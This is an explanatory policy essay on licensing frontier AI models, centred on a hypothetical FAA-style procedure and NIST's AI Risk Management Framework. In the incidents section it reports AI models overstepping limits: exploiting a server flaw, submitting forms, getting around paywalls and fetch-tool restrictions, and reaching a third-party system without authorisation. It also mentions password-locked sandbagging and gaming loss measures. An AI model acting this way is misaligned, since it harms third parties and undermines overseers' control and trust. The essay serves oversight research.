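# Licensing AI on risk assessments and external evaluations, with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a basis

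## The proposal to license AI and where it came from

A licence is government permission to do something that is illegal without it. Airlines need one to carry passengers, and banks need one to take deposits. Since 2023, some lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed requiring developers to have a licence to train or release a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT. A government body would license only developers that showed they met safety standards, which are written requirements that a developer or model can be checked against.

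The developer's evidence would usually consist of a risk assessment and an external evaluation. In the risk assessment, the developer documents what harm the model could cause, how likely and severe that harm is, and what reduces it. In the external evaluation, people working for a government or a private assessor test the model.

Risk assessments and external evaluations mean little without a standard to measure against, and proposals often look to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for one. NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance but does not regulate anyone. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which Congress had called for in a 2020 law. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Basing a licence on it would be a bigger step than it may seem, because it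 would turn voluntary guidance into requirements that an applicant could fail.

### Permission and the alternatives to it

Licensing means that someone needs the government's permission before they act, as when a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the test results and approved it. Governments also have weaker tools. Registration means telling the government about something without needing its permission, as parents do when they register a birth. Microsoft (2023) promised to support a national register of high-risk AI systems that the public could consult. A reporting duty requires someone to keep sending information. Companies listed on a US exchange, for example, file annual and quarterly accounts, but no official approves the quarter's figures in advance. California, New York and Illinois have taken this approach to frontier models, with laws that centre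 on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank.

Certification is an assessor's statement that a product or company meets a standard. When it is voluntary, as with many safety marks on kitchen appliances, the maker can sell without it, at the loss of some customers. Liability comes last, after harm has occurred. A restaurant that poisons a diner pays damages, although nobody had to approve the dish before it was served.

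A developer that only has to register its model or file a report can release the model as soon as it has done so, while a licence applicant has to wait for the government's decision. The licensing body can therefore stop a release just by failing to answer, so its staffing and speed matter far more than those of an office that keeps a register.

The names are a poor guide to strictness, though. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to "register" with the government, but they must also follow handling rules, go through security risk assessments and submit to inspections. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the programme among its precedents for requiring approval before anything reaches the market. Several of the texts that launched the AI proposal use "licensing" and "registration" close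 together, so it helps to look at what each text would have required.

### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put the idea of licensing AI to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Companies would test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results. His example of external testing was GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which the non-profit Alignment Research Center had examined for its ability to carry out certain actions on its own.

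Altman wanted a multi-stakeholder process, drawing on a broad range of experts and organisations, to write the safety standards and keep them up to date. He did not say what the standards should contain. He praised the AI RMF and added that OpenAI was researching how to apply it to the type of models it develops. Four months after NIST published the framework, then, one of the developers most likely to need a licence was still working out how to use it.

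Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), a five-point plan that put the AI RMF first, nine days after the hearing. Microsoft argued that building on the framework would be faster than starting again, because NIST had already spent a year and a half on it with government agencies, civil society groups and technology companies, including Microsoft. The plan suggested an executive order requiring firms that sell critical AI systems to the federal government to attest that they were implementing the framework. A new office at NIST could set the minimum standard. In July, Microsoft promised to implement the framework itself and to attest to its alignment with the framework in customer contracts.

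Licensing appears under the plan's third point. Microsoft endorsed Altman's call, asked for a new regulator to run the regime, and went further than he had on the conditions. A developer would notify the regulator before large training runs, carry out a comprehensive risk assessment for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, and have internal and external experts test the model extensively at several checkpoints. The assessed risk would determine how the developer could release the model, and monitoring would continue afterwards. The operators of the data centres that run these models would also need licences, with conditions on cybersecurity and physical security. Microsoft thought the amount of computing power used in training was a workable but imperfect first test of which models to cover, and wanted to replace it fairly soon with a test of capability.

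Microsoft's proposals for the AI RMF and for a licence are separate. The government would apply the AI RMF through its purchasing, starting with systems that affect people's rights or their access to services, and would rely on sellers' own statements that they comply. The licence would apply to a handful of very powerful models, and the framework is not among its listed conditions.

OpenAI returned to the subject on 12 June, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, was collecting views on how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) separates the two tools that Altman had combined. Developers might disclose and register training runs that they expect to produce highly capable models. They might need a licence to create models "likely to prove more capable than models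 previously shown to be safe". Licensees could then have to perform risk assessments before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards.

That threshold for needing a licence rises each time somebody shows a more capable model to be safe. It therefore depends on an agreed way of showing that a model is safe, but OpenAI acknowledged elsewhere in the same comment that the basics of outside assessment were unsettled, including how to choose assessors with the right expertise and incentives and what to measure a model against.

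In September, the leaders of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, produced their own version. Their one-page framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, calls for an independent oversight body to license AI developers. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for licences, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. Alongside licensing, the senators wanted people harmed by AI to have a right to sue.

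Their scope was much wider than the companies had in mind, covering both sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which may be small and cheap to build. The text is vague about the requirements for a licence, where it most needs to be firm. Its licensing section says that companies should "register". It asks developers to have a testing programme but does not define a pass, so on a literal reading a company could comply by running tests and filing the results, whatever they were. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, commented that licensing AI firms properly would first require defining the safety, responsibility and harm at stake.

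Risk assessment, outside testing, licensing and the NIST framework were all under discussion by the autumn of 2023, but nobody in this group had made compliance with the framework a condition of a licence.

### The case for asking first

The fullest argument for the idea came in July 2023 from Anderljung and colleagues, 24 people from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note in the paper, not every author endorses every claim. The paper is not independent of the company proposals. It cites the same four licensed industries as OpenAI's comment, in the same order: air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

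"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models a little more narrowly than common usage does, as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. Foundation models are models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The definition says "could" because the rules have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. As a rough first cut, the paper suggests covering models trained with more than some very large amount of computation, perhaps 10^26 operations, which was probably more than any developer had used at the time. The paper admits that the definition is not precise enough for a regulation.

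The paper argues that three features of these models call for regulation. The first is what it calls the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, though it acknowledges that other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Even without such jumps, users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, for instance by telling it to reason step by step or by connecting it to a search engine. A test on release day can therefore miss what the same model will do a year later.

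The next problem is deployment safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people find wordings that get around the refusals. Developers also often can't tell from a request whether the output will be used for harm, because the same persuasive copy can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

The proliferation problem is that leading AI models can be copied. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished model costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023 on condition that they not share it, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. DeepMind had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. These examples may not be typical.

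Together, these features make a case against relying on punishment. Suppose a developer releases a model without realising that it can do something dangerous, and copies spread to criminals or hostile governments. Fining the developer will not bring the copies back. Rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals or banks, do not help much either, since these criminals and governments are not in a regulated sector. This makes it attractive to check models before release, and perhaps before training. The paper gives several reasons for starting that early: thieves can steal an unreleased model, companies use new models internally first, and some models may never go on general release. It cites the precedent of experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights.

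What would the developer have to show? Anderljung and colleagues propose four minimum standards:

- The developer assesses the risks thoroughly, using tests of dangerous capabilities and of controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer or user intends. A capability counts as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model.
- External experts examine the model independently. They need enough skill, time, money and access to do it properly, because a shallow audit gives false assurance.
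- A standard protocol ties the release decision to the assessed risk. At one end the model goes out with no extra restrictions. If the assessment is inconclusive, the developer limits who receives the model and watches it closely for a period such as 12 months. If some uses are dangerous and others safe, it adds safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If severe risks remain that nobody can confidently reduce, it does not release the model and considers deleting it.
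- The developer keeps watching after release, repeats a lighter assessment every few months, and tightens the restrictions if the risk turns out to be higher.

One argument for licensing AI is that dangerous capabilities are hard to find by testing. But if that is true, an official who relies on tests to grant licences will sometimes license a dangerous model. The paper's fourth standard is meant to address this problem, and it works reasonably well for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, where the company can restrict or withdraw it overnight. It does not help with a model that people have already downloaded. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that developers not publish potentially dangerous models openly until they can demonstrate that release is safe.

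The paper is also more cautious about licensing than the company proposals were. It describes increasingly strict ways to make developers comply, from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority with power to investigate and fine, and finally licensing. It considers licensing "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and the other approaches look inadequate. It says that licensing the systems of 2023 might well burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also warns that early rules could become fixed while the science is still immature, that the industry could capture regulators who lack expertise, and that regulation could strengthen the companies already in the lead.

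More immediately, the paper calls for investment in standards, test methods and expert staff, because it argues that no robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities yet exists. It suggests that practices piloted by developers could grow into national standards, such as NIST's AI RMF, and that these could eventually become the basis of legal requirements. Of all the 2023 texts, it comes closest to linking the framework to a licence, though it treats that link as something still to be developed.

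As of December 2026, no US statute requires a licence to train or release an AI model. Three frontier AI bills are before Congress, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one of them as a full licensing regime. The Trump administration already operates an unpublished framework, which *The Many Open Questions...* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system.

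## The life of a licence, from application to revocation

The proposals of 2023 listed conditions for a licence but barely described how a developer would get one. The fullest account of the procedure is *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report that borrows the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) method for approving new types of aircraft. The regulator in the report is a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" inside the Department of Energy. Developers would deal with this agency from their first plans for a model until they withdraw the model from use, and at several points they would have to wait for the agency's approval.

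Suppose that an invented company, Tamarack, wants to train a general-purpose model on rented computers and sell access to it through a website.

### One licence or several

Tamarack would first need to know how many licences to apply for. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the work into setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and each stage could need its own licence. In the paper's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another to release it. The government could instead issue a single licence at the start, with conditions for every later stage. It could also license only deployment and review at that point how the developer had trained the model, but this would be too late if someone had stolen the model during training.

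*Certified Safe* combines the three stages into one process for each model. The agency approves the training, then the release, and checks the data centre's security along the way.

A licence can also cover the company as a whole. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was closer to this approach, since its conditions were programmes that a developer had to maintain. Tamarack would apply once and could then release new models as long as it maintained its programmes. But nobody in government would have to decide whether a particular model was safe, and the case for licensing rests largely on the danger that a new model will have abilities its developer did not expect. Licensing each model requires that decision, but it also means many more applications. *Certified Safe* assumed that developers release a new generation every one to two years, whereas Anthropic alone released several Claude models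 in 2026.

### Getting permission to train

Tamarack first discusses its plans informally with agency staff, then reports how much computation it expects to use. The cut-off is 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, during training. This includes pretraining, when the model learns from a vast body of text, and fine-tuning, when the developer adapts it to a use such as answering questions. Developers that stay well below the cut-off usually go no further. Tamarack plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations, so it must apply for a licence.

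A developer could lie about its plans. *Certified Safe* treats this as one of the easier problems, because few data centres can handle a large training run and spending on that scale is hard to hide. However, the paper relied on a federal duty to report large computing clusters, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed it. A licensing law would have to restore that duty.

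Tamarack then applies for a training authorisation. It files:

- a full description of the model, its training data and the planned release
- a timeline with the number of operations for each stage of training
- forecasts of the model's abilities at various points in training, with a range around each
- the safety measures it will use during training, which should be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast
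- the security arrangements at every site that will hold the model.

A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts checks the application and examines the forecasts most closely. Tamarack might predict that, a third of the way through training, the model will solve 40 to 50 per cent of a standard set of programming problems. Tamarack pays for security the model does not need if it forecasts too high, and risks a halt in the middle of an expensive run if it forecasts too low. It is not allowed to train the model without authorisation, which it is unlikely to get unless the board finds the forecasts reasonable.

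Particular skills are hard to forecast, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. When OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its models had improved at predicting text since GPT-3.5, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The board would therefore have the most trouble checking forecasts of particular skills, which are the most important ones.

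During training, Tamarack tests saved copies of the model against its forecasts while inspectors check the safety and security measures. If the copy saved a third of the way through solves, say, 70 per cent of the programming problems, Tamarack has to revise its later forecasts, and if these are now much higher, it must tighten security. The board can also pause the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that, a third of the way through training, already matches the best in the world and is likely to improve a lot more.

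### Getting permission to release

While the model trains, the agency and Tamarack write the documents that the final decision will be based on. The agency writes most of the certification basis, which lists every requirement the model must meet before release. Tamarack writes most of the certification plan, which lists the experiments that will show whether the model meets those requirements.

In aviation these requirements are exact. Emergency lights must give the required level of light for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Most requirements come from a standing federal code, but the FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. For Tamarack's model, a standard requirement might be a low rate of harmful answers on a published test for bias. If tests during training show that the model will be able to browse the web by itself, the agency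 might add a special condition that it reliably obeys robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a website's owner doesn't want automated visitors to access.

But nobody has written the equivalent of the aviation code for AI. *Certified Safe* offers no list of requirements and says an adequate one would probably be longer than the whole report. It rates both writing the requirements and showing that they have been met as "deep" challenges, which could make the scheme fail without a lot more work. Vague requirements would leave the decision to the board's judgment, while very specific ones could give false comfort, because a model might pass every listed test and still be dangerous in a way the list didn't cover.

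After training ends, Tamarack runs the experiments, using methods that elicit the most harmful behaviour the model is capable of. If a requirement is too abstract for one test to settle, Tamarack submits a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. The agency has full access to the model. Its staff watch some of the experiments and repeat a sample, and they may keep the choice of sample secret. They may also run their own private tests.

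These checks matter because the applicant still produces most of the evidence. Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to waive a requirement for its 737 MAX aircraft and hid what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021 it had to pay more than $2.5 billion in a fraud case over the plane.

If the board doubts that Tamarack's model will refuse to help with cyberattacks, it can ask for more evidence. If the model does fall short, Tamarack can retrain it, but must then repeat a large share of the tests. Tamarack can instead ask for a narrower release, say to a few vetted security firms, where the requirement to refuse might not apply. A company in a hurry would probably choose the narrower release, so it matters a lot whether the company then keeps to the limits.

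If the board is satisfied, Tamarack receives a deployment card that sets out those limits, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. Any deployment that the card does not authorise is illegal.

Tamarack could still cheat by getting one model approved and serving another. It could also submit a model that imitates a weaker one until somebody types a password, which researchers have shown is possible. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, fitted with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. In 2015 an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told regulators the truth. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers, who may also be the best way to discover that a company is secretly using an unapproved model internally.

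### Who would need a licence

Tamarack went through this process because it planned to use more than 10^26 operations. A great advantage of a compute threshold is that both sides can apply it before the model exists.

The disadvantage is that developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation. On a standard multiple-choice exam, Mistral-7B, a small model from late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times its size. Anticipating this, *Certified Safe* proposes letting the agency include models that fall slightly below the threshold or have unusual designs. Developers have since gone further than the proposal anticipated. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train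 most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance benchmarks. The count includes the later stages of training, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

The word "most" means that Anthropic's largest models could exceed the figure. Even so, if Tamarack were as efficient as Anthropic, it might train a near-frontier model with 6 × 10^25 operations and never need to apply for a licence.

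One response is to lower the threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that 10^26 on its own could miss capable models and that the company had been proposing 10^25 since June. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure would burden smaller companies. He says it is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure weakens that comparison, because some of its leading models used less than a tenth of the compute Sacks assumed. His concern about costs still applies, since a lower threshold would also cover more small developers.

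A capability trigger would depend on what the model can do, which before training can only be forecast. The law could require a licence for any model that its developer expects to match the strongest existing ones, however little computation it uses. But this would change Tamarack's incentives, because a low forecast could let the company avoid the procedure altogether, whereas under a compute threshold it risks a halt in training.

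Spending is easier to verify. State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill, SB 27, in California on 7 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says it covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting both computing and pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The bill restricts how these companies use computing power and new models for research. It does not set up a licence of the kind Tamarack needs, but a licensing law could borrow the trigger. No start-up would cross it by accident, but it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to copy the leaders.

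A licensing law could also offer a fast track. *Certified Safe* includes some elements of one. Small changes to an existing model may not need a board, the board can take a smaller role when the applicant is experienced, and data centres can obtain certification in advance. In 2023, OpenAI suggested licensing only models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, which would go further by exempting most models behind the frontier. A fast track for experienced applicants would mostly help the companies already in the lead.

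### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has since suggested a different way of deciding when a developer should stop. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) argues that perplexity could help developers compare models and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Testers give the model unseen text and record the probability *p* it assigns to each actual next word fragment. The loss is the average of −log *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI runs the test on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at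 about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt a series of common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman took up the idea of successive limits in an essay on 30 November. Under such limits, Tamarack could train freely until its loss approached the next one, and would then have to wait until its monitoring was good enough.

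This looks like a series of training authorisations, except that Tamarack would grant them to itself. The Rupture Brief points out that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. SB 27 could give that job to the government. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, it leaves room for limits on how fast and how far capabilities may advance, and the government would decide how those limits change over time.

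Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results.
- It is easy to game. A company can make its loss look worse without making the finished model any weaker.
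- If rules limit only pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous path.

The figures he published support the first point. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The evaluations behind these scores used different settings, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is larger than the 10-point gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7.

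A limit on loss might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. At a given perplexity, their capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit had given companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

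Companies' results are also hard to compare because each company tests on its own data. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* that the numbers will not be comparable until everyone uses the same unseen text. A licensing body could keep a secret collection of text and run every applicant's model on it. A company could still make its model look worse than it is, which is a serious weakness because applicants benefit from doing badly on the test.

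Kaplan nevertheless considers loss a far better measure of capability than training compute. Anthropic would combine several measures: what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of AI development is done by AI. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes would take part. This would be much more work for a licensing body than checking one number, but Tamarack would find it harder to cheat.

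### Keeping the licence

Tamarack's certificate has no expiry date. *Certified Safe* considers regular renewal unnecessary when the frontier moves so quickly, and relies instead on duties that last as long as the model is in use. Tamarack and the agency must periodically retest the model with the latest techniques for drawing out its capabilities, Tamarack must report incidents, and inspectors must visit. The drawback is that the agency has to find a reason to take the certificate away, whereas under a fixed term Tamarack would regularly have to show that the model was still safe.

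The model will also change. If users find a way around its refusals, Tamarack will want to fine-tune it to stop them. Tamarack tells the agency, usually keeps the model running, and repeats some of the tests if the change is significant.

It is harder to say when an update amounts to a new model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more capable than 3.5, but a measure of loss would hardly have shown the difference. SB 27 is much stricter. It makes the largest developers wait before they use a new model to automate their own research, and the wait starts from the last change to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. That suits a waiting period, but if every change to the weights required a new licence, Tamarack would have to reapply for each safety fix and might delay some. The rule would also miss improvements that don't change the weights, such as connecting the model to better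 software. It would make more sense to require fresh approval when tests show that an update has taken the model well beyond the abilities the board approved.

### Incidents, suspension and revocation

*Certified Safe* calls for a central database of incidents that includes near misses. An example from October 2026 shows how broad the reporting duty would need to be. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic notified each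 agency and briefed the White House.

Anthropic discovered these cases during evaluations and internal use, and found that they had minimal real-world impact. If Tamarack had to report only serious harm caused by its public service, it could have left all of them unreported. A useful reporting condition would cover unauthorised actions even when they do little damage, including during testing and internal use.

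Licensing rules would have to bind testers too, because a licensing body that tested models itself could cause the incidents it was meant to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 43 trials of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of them, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

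The other difficulty is speed, because a reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident is of little use if discovery takes months. Claude gained unauthorised access to a real third-party system in January 2026, and Anthropic found out only in August or later. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) but missed the relevant set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found no other case as severe.

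Even if Tamarack had to report incidents within three days of discovering them, the government would have learned of the January incident about seven months late. Tamarack's licence would need to require it to keep complete logs and search them continuously, and to set deadlines for both the search and the report. The agency might also want someone other than Tamarack's own model to check a sample.

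After a report, the agency must decide how much of the service to stop. Under *Certified Safe*, it can fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate, depending on what inspectors find. The FAA similarly grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024 until they were inspected. A suspension can be partial. If Tamarack's model had filed a false form with a county office while browsing for a customer, the agency could switch off web browsing, demand new tests and leave the rest of the service running. Revocation would make more sense if Tamarack had hidden the incident or served a model that the board had never approved.

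Neither order would necessarily stop Tamarack from using the model in its own laboratory. To handle cases like Anthropic's, the agency would also need to set conditions on testing and internal use, starting in the training authorisation, and have the power to halt both.

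## What NIST's AI Risk Management Framework contains

The imagined regulator in *Certified Safe* had no list of requirements for Tamarack's model. People often suggest starting from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is about 40 pages long. Most of it concerns how an organisation should find, measure and reduce the risks of its AI systems. It contains very little about how well any particular system has to perform.

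### Where it came from

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021, gave NIST two years to develop the framework. The statute, as reproduced on FindLaw, specifies a "voluntary risk management framework", so NIST could not write a binding one. The framework had to provide standards and methods for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It also had to include common definitions of terms such as safety and fairness, offer case studies, and align with international standards where appropriate. It could not require anyone to use a particular product.

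NIST began developing the framework with a public request for information, then held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. More than 240 organisations contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* resource page. NIST wanted the framework to work for any AI technology, in any sector, under any country's laws, which explains much of its vagueness. For example, both OpenAI and a hospital buying software to read X-rays can use it.

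### Risk and trustworthiness

The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The consequences include harm to individuals, society and the environment as well as to the organisation itself.

NIST does not say how to combine likelihood and severity. Multiplying them is simplest, but it treats a one in ten chance of losing $1 million the same as a one in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion, because the expected loss is $100,000 in both cases. Many people would worry far more about the possible $1 billion loss. The choice of method matters a lot for frontier models, where the case for licensing depends on harms that may be unlikely but would be enormous.

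NIST then lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable, meaning that the system does what it is meant to do and keeps doing it
- safe, meaning that under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient against attacks and unexpected events
- accountable and transparent, so that people can get information about the system and its outputs
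- explainable and interpretable, so that people can understand how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. When data are scarce, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. It leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgment.

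### The four functions

The core of the framework consists of four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, whom it could affect and how | 5 | 18 |
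| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides which risks to act on, responds to them and monitors the results | 4 | 13 |

Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve. Map 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." If Tamarack followed the framework, it would start by writing down how much risk it would accept. Under Measure 2.6, it would show that its model was safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Under Manage 1.1, it would decide whether development or deployment should go ahead.

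These are roughly the steps of a licensing decision, except that Tamarack sets the limit, judges the evidence and grants the permission. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". Tamarack could therefore use staff from another team instead of outsiders, whereas Altman, Microsoft, and Anderljung and colleagues all wanted external testing.

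The framework covers many of the right subjects, and a licensing body could take most of the topics for its requirements from it. Under Manage 2.4, organisations should have a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and should assign people responsibility for doing so. Under Manage 4.3, they should tell affected communities about incidents and errors.

But NIST says the actions are not a checklist, and that some organisations may choose only some of the categories and subcategories. It expects most to set up the Govern function and then move to Map, but they can work in almost any order. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say they use the framework after doing very different things.

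### The Playbook and the profiles

Two kinds of supplement make the framework more specific. One is the Playbook, an online companion that suggests practical steps for achieving the framework's outcomes. Like the framework, it is voluntary, and users can pick the suggestions that suit them.

A profile adapts the framework to one technology, sector or use. NIST's examples include a profile for hiring and one for fair housing. An organisation can also write a current profile of how it manages risk and a target profile of how it wants to manage risk, then plan how to close the gap. NIST doesn't prescribe a template, and other bodies can write profiles. The State Department published one on AI and human rights, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page listed in January 2025.

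The most relevant profile for a company like Tamarack is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), whose subtitle is *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and whose number is NIST AI 600-1. It covers models that produce text, images, audio or video. NIST wrote it under the executive order that President Trump later revoked, but kept the profile on its website. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

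- CBRN information or capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- Confabulation: false statements that the model presents with confidence
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content
- Data privacy
- Environmental impacts
- Harmful bias or homogenisation, which includes outputs that are too alike
- Human-AI configuration: for example, people relying on a system too much or becoming emotionally entangled with it
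- Information integrity: for example, disinformation on a large scale
- Information security: easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves
- Intellectual property
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content
- Value chain and component integration: problems with data or software from other suppliers.

The list is in alphabetical order. That is the only reason weapons of mass destruction come first.

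The profile suggests actions for each risk and arranges them under the framework's subcategories. Every action has a code, a sentence or more of advice, and tags for the risks it addresses. For instance, GV-1.3-002, the second action under Govern 1.3, suggests setting minimum performance thresholds and reviewing them as part of the "go/no-go" decision on deployment. Its tags include CBRN and confabulation. GV-1.3-003 suggests having a test plan ready before developing highly capable models, to check periodically for CBRN and offensive hacking risks. GV-1.3-007 suggests a plan for halting a system whose risk is unacceptable.

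These sensible suggestions come closer to the conditions of a licence than anything in the main framework, but they lack numbers. An applicant that set a very lenient threshold would follow GV-1.3-002 as faithfully as one that set a strict threshold.

The profile contains 212 actions under 49 of the 72 subcategories. None falls under Manage 1.1, which covers the decision whether to go ahead. The gaps exist partly because the public working group that helped NIST develop the profile concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, disclosing incidents, and content provenance (tracing where content came from). About 70 actions are tagged for information integrity and about 30 for chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) risks, so anyone using the profile to license frontier models would find much more guidance on deepfakes than on bioweapons.

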